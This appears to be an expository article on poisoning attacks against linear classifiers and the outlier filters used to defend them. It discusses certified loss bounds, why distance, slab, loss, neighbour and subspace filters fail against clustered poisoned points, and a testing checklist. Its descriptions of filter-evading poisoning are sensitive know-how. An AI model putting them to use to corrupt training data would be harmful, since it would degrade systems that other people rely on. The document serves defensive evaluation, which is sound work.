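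Even attackers who know the filter can differ greatly in skill. With 30% bad points added to the digit task, an attack by Koh and colleagues raised the error by 7.5 percentage points, while one that Steinhardt and colleagues published a year earlier raised it by 39. Koh and colleagues suggest that they may have tuned their attack poorly for such a large share of bad points. A defender who ran only the weaker attack would have greatly overestimated the filter's protection.

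### A bound that covers every attack

Steinhardt and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating an approximate upper bound, or certificate, on the loss that any attack can cause. Suppose the filter accepts a fixed set of labelled points, such as a ball around each true class centre. The support vector machine then minimises the total hinge loss over all weight vectors up to some length. The argument has four steps:

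1. On a large enough sample, the classifier's average loss on fresh data is close to its average loss on the clean training points.
2. Adding the loss of the bad points that pass the filter can only raise the total, because the hinge loss is never negative.
3. Training picks the weights with the lowest total loss, so the total is no higher than it would be for any other permitted weights w.
4. Under those weights w, each bad point adds at most M(w), the largest loss that any accepted point can have.

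There are η/(1 − η) bad points for every clean one. If L(w) is the average loss of the clean points under w, the trained classifier's average clean loss is therefore at most

L(w) + η/(1 − η) · M(w).

The bound holds for every permitted w, so the defender can search for the w that minimizes it. This is a convex problem, which standard methods solve reliably. Stopping the search early gives a looser but still valid bound. The earlier hinge-loss bound is the special case w = w*/γ, where L(w) = 0 and M(w) = 1 + R/γ.

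For a distance filter, M(w) has a simple formula. Let μ be the centre of the class labelled y. The lowest score y w·x in a ball of radius R around μ is y w·μ − R‖w‖, so the largest loss is

1 − y w·μ + R‖w‖,

or zero if this is negative. M(w) is the larger of the values for the two classes. A bad point can do less harm when the class centres are far from the boundary and more when the radius is large.

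For example, the best linear classifier has an error of 0.13% on the earlier pair of Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions, which have variance 1 in every direction and centres 3 from the boundary. With R = 12 and η = 1%, the best weights for the bound have length 0.63. Clean points then have an average loss of 2.3%, and the worst accepted point has a loss of about 6.6, which adds 6.7%. The bound is therefore 9.0%.

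A stricter filter barely helps in this example. Discarding 30% of the clean data lowers R only to about 10.3 and the bound to 7.9%. In 10,000 dimensions, with the same distance between the classes and R = 103, the bound rises to 48%. The bound limits the hinge loss, so the actual error may be much lower.

The calculation also produces a candidate attack, which can be used to check how tight the bound is. The worst-case loss is at least as high as the total loss from training on the clean data and the candidate bad points. For a fixed filter, the gap between this loss and the bound shrinks towards zero as the number of bad points grows. However, both include the loss on bad points, so the loss on clean points alone can be lower if the classifier fits the bad points poorly.

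### What the certificate assumes

The certificate relies on two approximations. The first is that loss on the clean training points predicts loss on fresh data. Limiting the length of the weight vector helps to ensure this, but the approximation is less reliable when there are more features than examples, as in two of the datasets below.

The second approximation is that the filter doesn't discard clean points that matter to the classifier. This is less safe to assume when the cut-off is strict. A defender can check it by training on the clean data with and without the filter and comparing the errors.

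The defender has to run the calculation on clean data, because L(w) is the loss on clean points alone. The version that uses the true class centres also requires knowing them. Someone with only a corrupted training set has neither. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using the certificate to compare defences at the design stage, on datasets known to be clean. The certificate doesn't guarantee the performance of a classifier trained later on other data.

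### Results with the true class centres

Steinhardt and colleagues tested a distance filter together with what they call a slab filter, which projects each point onto the line between the two class centres and discards it if the projection is too far from the centre of its own class. This limits how far a bad point can lie towards the other class, so their results describe a stronger defence than a norm filter alone.

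Support vector machines trained on the filtered data had the following errors. Percentages of bad points are relative to the clean data.

| Task | Clean examples | Features | Error with no attack | Bad points added | Error with true centres | Error with centres from corrupted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 1% | 30% | At most 4% | 40% |
| Photos of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1% | 30% | At most 4% | 22% |
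| Film reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 12% | 3% | 23% | Not tested |

The 4% figures are the highest errors caused by any attack Steinhardt and colleagues tried. The certificates limit the error to 7% for the digits and 10% for the photos, subject to the two approximations. On these tasks, the trained classifier usually fitted the bad points almost perfectly, so the bound was also close to the actual loss on clean data.

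The film reviews were far easier to attack, even though the filter knew the true centres. Each feature records a word, and many words have little to do with whether a review is positive. These words increase the distances between reviews without separating the classes, so a radius large enough to accept most clean reviews also accepts harmful ones.

The worst-case error for film reviews may be higher than 23%. A corrupted review must consist of whole words, and finding the most harmful combination exactly was too slow. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore used an approximate method for the attack and ignored the whole-word requirement for the upper bound, which left a wide gap between the error the attack caused and the bound.

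Ding, Yang and Huang (2020) argue in *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* that how much room an attacker has depends more on the data's intrinsic dimension than on the number of features. They measure intrinsic dimension by how many balls of half the radius are needed to cover the data in a given ball. Points spread evenly over a ten-dimensional flat surface have an intrinsic dimension of about ten, even if each point has 10,000 coordinates.

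The norm filter's radius also depends on how many directions the data varies in. If Gaussian points have variance 1 along ten directions and none along the others, their typical distance from the centre is about 3.2, and a radius of R = 5.5 keeps nearly all of them. By the averaging formula, an attacker must then control about 13% of the retained data to cancel the clean average, compared with about 0.8% when all 10,000 directions have variance 1.

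### Results with corrupted centres

Replacing the true centres with the means of the corrupted classes raised the error on digits from at most 4% to 40%. The bad points moved the class means, which rotated the line that the slab filter uses. The attacker could then place points far outside the region that the original filter would have accepted, and the distance filter alone did not stop them.

The digit task remained fairly safe when the attacker added at most 5% bad points. The highest average training loss was then 0.12, which limits the error on clean training points to about 12%. This bound is less certain than the one for true centres because computing it requires choosing all the bad points jointly. Steinhardt and colleagues solved part of that problem by random sampling, which can miss the worst case.

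A defender can reduce this danger by using verified examples or a median to set the centres. But accurate centres aren't always enough, because the attack on the film reviews succeeded even when the filter used the true centres.

### Five filters on a 3% budget

Koh and colleagues first released their study in 2018, and a journal version followed later. They tested five filters:

- The distance filter discards points far from the mean of their class.
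- The slab filter checks distance only along the line between the class means.
- The loss filter trains a classifier on all the data and discards the points that it fits worst.
- The subspace filter finds the main directions in which the data vary and discards points that lie far outside them.
- The neighbour filter discards points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

Koh and colleagues ran five filters separately. Each filter's standard for normal data came from the corrupted data, and each removed 5% of each class. The attacker knew the training method, the clean training set and the test set, and could add bad points equal to 3% of the clean data. Koh and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it raised the error under all five filters. The table gives the strongest results.

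| Task | Error with no attack | Lowest error under attack across the filters tested |
|---|---|---|
| Spam (Enron) | 3% | 24% |
| Film reviews | 12% | 29% |
| Photos of dogs and fish | 1% | 8% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.7% | Almost unchanged |

With only 1% bad points, the attack on spam already raised the error to 13%. Older attacks had failed against the same filters. Even the 2017 method of Steinhardt and colleagues, with some improvements, raised the spam error only to 10% when the defender used the loss filter. A year later, an improved attack raised it to almost 24% whichever filter the defender chose. A test in 2017 would therefore have made the loss filter look much safer than it was.

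Of the five filters, the distance filter was essential, because without it a few distant points could change the classifier almost arbitrarily. The slab filter lowered the error by a few more percentage points. Without the slab filter, one attack using 1% bad points raised the error to 4% on digits and 8% on photos. The neighbour and subspace filters contributed almost nothing.

These tests gave the attacker more power than many real attackers would have. The attacker knew the exact test set, which few real attackers do. In the photo task, the attacker could also choose any feature values, whereas a real one has to supply an image that produces them. The attacker's emails needed only valid word counts, so a person reading one might find it meaningless and remove it.

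### Why the filters failed

Most of the filters test a point by comparing it with the rest of the training data, which includes the other bad points. When bad points lie close together, each has near neighbours, so the neighbour filter classes it as normal. A large enough group can also change the main directions that the subspace filter treats as normal.

An attacker loses little by grouping the bad points. Koh and colleagues proved that, for support vector machines and logistic regression, bad points at no more than one location per class can produce any weights that scattered bad points can. The result holds when the filter accepts a fixed convex region for each class, such as a ball.

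The distance filter is harder to mislead in this way, and the bad points in these attacks hardly moved the class means. Its weakness is the size of the region it accepts. On the spam data, an attack that assumed the centres would not move did only a few percentage points worse than one that allowed for their movement, so estimating the centres better would have helped little.

The loss filter failed because a bad point can have a low loss after training. If the bad points change the weights, the new classifier fits them well, and some clean points have a higher loss instead.

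A direction filter or Sever can still detect grouped bad points, because they may increase the variance in the direction they share.

### Stronger penalties and secrecy

On the spam data with the distance filter, a stronger penalty on large weights generally increased the error, even though such a penalty limits the influence of a single example. Koh and colleagues explain that a heavily penalised classifier is less able to fit the bad and clean points together, so it fits the clean points less well.

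Weakening the penalty worked against only some attacks. With a tenth of the original penalty, the error fell below 10% under one attack but was still 22% under another. A weak penalty also lets the classifier fit chance patterns in a small sample. A defender should therefore test several penalties under attack rather than choose one only by its accuracy on clean data.

Keeping the training method secret also offered little protection. The attacks assumed a fully trained support vector machine, but they still worked when the defender used logistic regression or made only one pass over the data. The exception was the loss filter, which depends on the trained classifier, so the bad points were easier to detect when the attacker guessed the training method wrong.

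An attacker may have less control when data arrive in a stream. Wang and colleagues studied an attacker who can insert examples only at certain times and doesn't know what will arrive later. Filters worked well when the classes were easy to separate, but attacks could be powerful on harder problems. They found the slab filter promising, although their filters relied on verified data.

### Searching for the best points to discard

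A defender could account for the combined effect of bad points by looking for the set of points whose removal leaves the widest margin, instead of scoring points one at a time. Ding and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete even in a simplified version with a single class, so no known method solves every large instance quickly. Getting arbitrarily close to the best answer is also hard in the worst case.

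Another filter keeps points in dense regions and discards isolated points and small clusters. If the clean data fill their region densely enough, a limited number of bad points outside it look sparse by comparison. The analysis of this filter requires a sample size that depends on the data's intrinsic dimension rather than the number of features. Bad points inside the dense region remain a problem, as they do for a distance filter.

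### Evidence since these studies

The main experiments date from 2017 and 2018 and use small, standard datasets. A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no new test of a distance filter on a linear classifier against an attacker who knew the filter. The search did not separately cover classifiers trained on frozen neural-network features, so tests on those may exist.

Frozen features are the outputs of a neural network that stays fixed while a linear classifier trains on them. The photo task is an early example, with 2,048 features from an image network called Inception-v3. The result on that task was better than on text, but it comes from one small dataset and an old network, so it doesn't show how a distance filter would perform on the features of current models.

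*The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) lists removing outliers by their distance from class centres as a defence against poisoning. *SAGE* (2026) cleans training data by comparing examples with a verified set. It leaves tests against attackers who adapt to this defence for future work, and makes no claim about an attacker who knows which examples are in the verified set.

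*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) considers an adversary who changes labels to alter the prediction for one chosen test point. This goal differs from raising the overall error, so the paper doesn't update the earlier experiments.

### A checklist for practitioners

Testing should start on a clean dataset that resembles the real training data in size, features and class balance. The tester decides in advance how much error is acceptable and what share of the data an attacker could control, then computes the certificate for the planned filter. If the certified error is acceptable and both approximations hold, the filter is adequate for that dataset.

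If the certified error is too high, the tester should run attacks designed with knowledge of the features, scaling, centre, cut-off and training method. If an attack causes too much error, the design needs to change. If the attacks fail, the tester still doesn't know whether the filter is safe, because the bound may be loose or the attacks may be weak. Running time is no longer a good reason to skip this test, since the fastest attack by Koh and colleagues raised the spam error to 17% in 27 seconds.

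The table covers these tests and further checks on the real training data.

| What to measure | Warning | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible share of bad points in each class | It exceeds the share that the filter removes from that class | Remove more points, or rank all distances together and remove more than the overall share of bad points |
| Cut-off radius compared with the distance from each class centre to the boundary | The accepted region extends far into the other class | Drop uninformative features, use features that separate the classes better, or add a slab filter |
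| Certified error on the clean test dataset | It exceeds the acceptable error | Change the features or the filter, then recalculate |
| Error under label flips and under attacks designed for the filter | Any attack exceeds the acceptable error | Add a direction check, or limit how much data each source can supply |
| Error under attack with several weight penalties | A stronger penalty raises the error | Choose the penalty by its results under attack as well as on clean data |
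| Distance between the filter's centres and the means of verified examples | The gap is much larger than sampling error would explain | Use the verified means or a median as the centres |
| Variance of the retained points in every direction, compared with a clean sample of the same size | One direction has far more variance than in the clean sample | Inspect the points that are extreme in that direction, and add a direction filter |
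| Types of examples that the filter discards | Most come from one language, source or other legitimate group | Give that group its own centre or a larger radius |
| Error on verified examples kept out of training, before and after adding new data | The error rises by more than chance would explain | Leave out the new data and check where they came from |

The verified examples for the last check should include every important group of inputs. The average error can be low even when the error on a small group is large, so the tester should also compare the error for each group separately.
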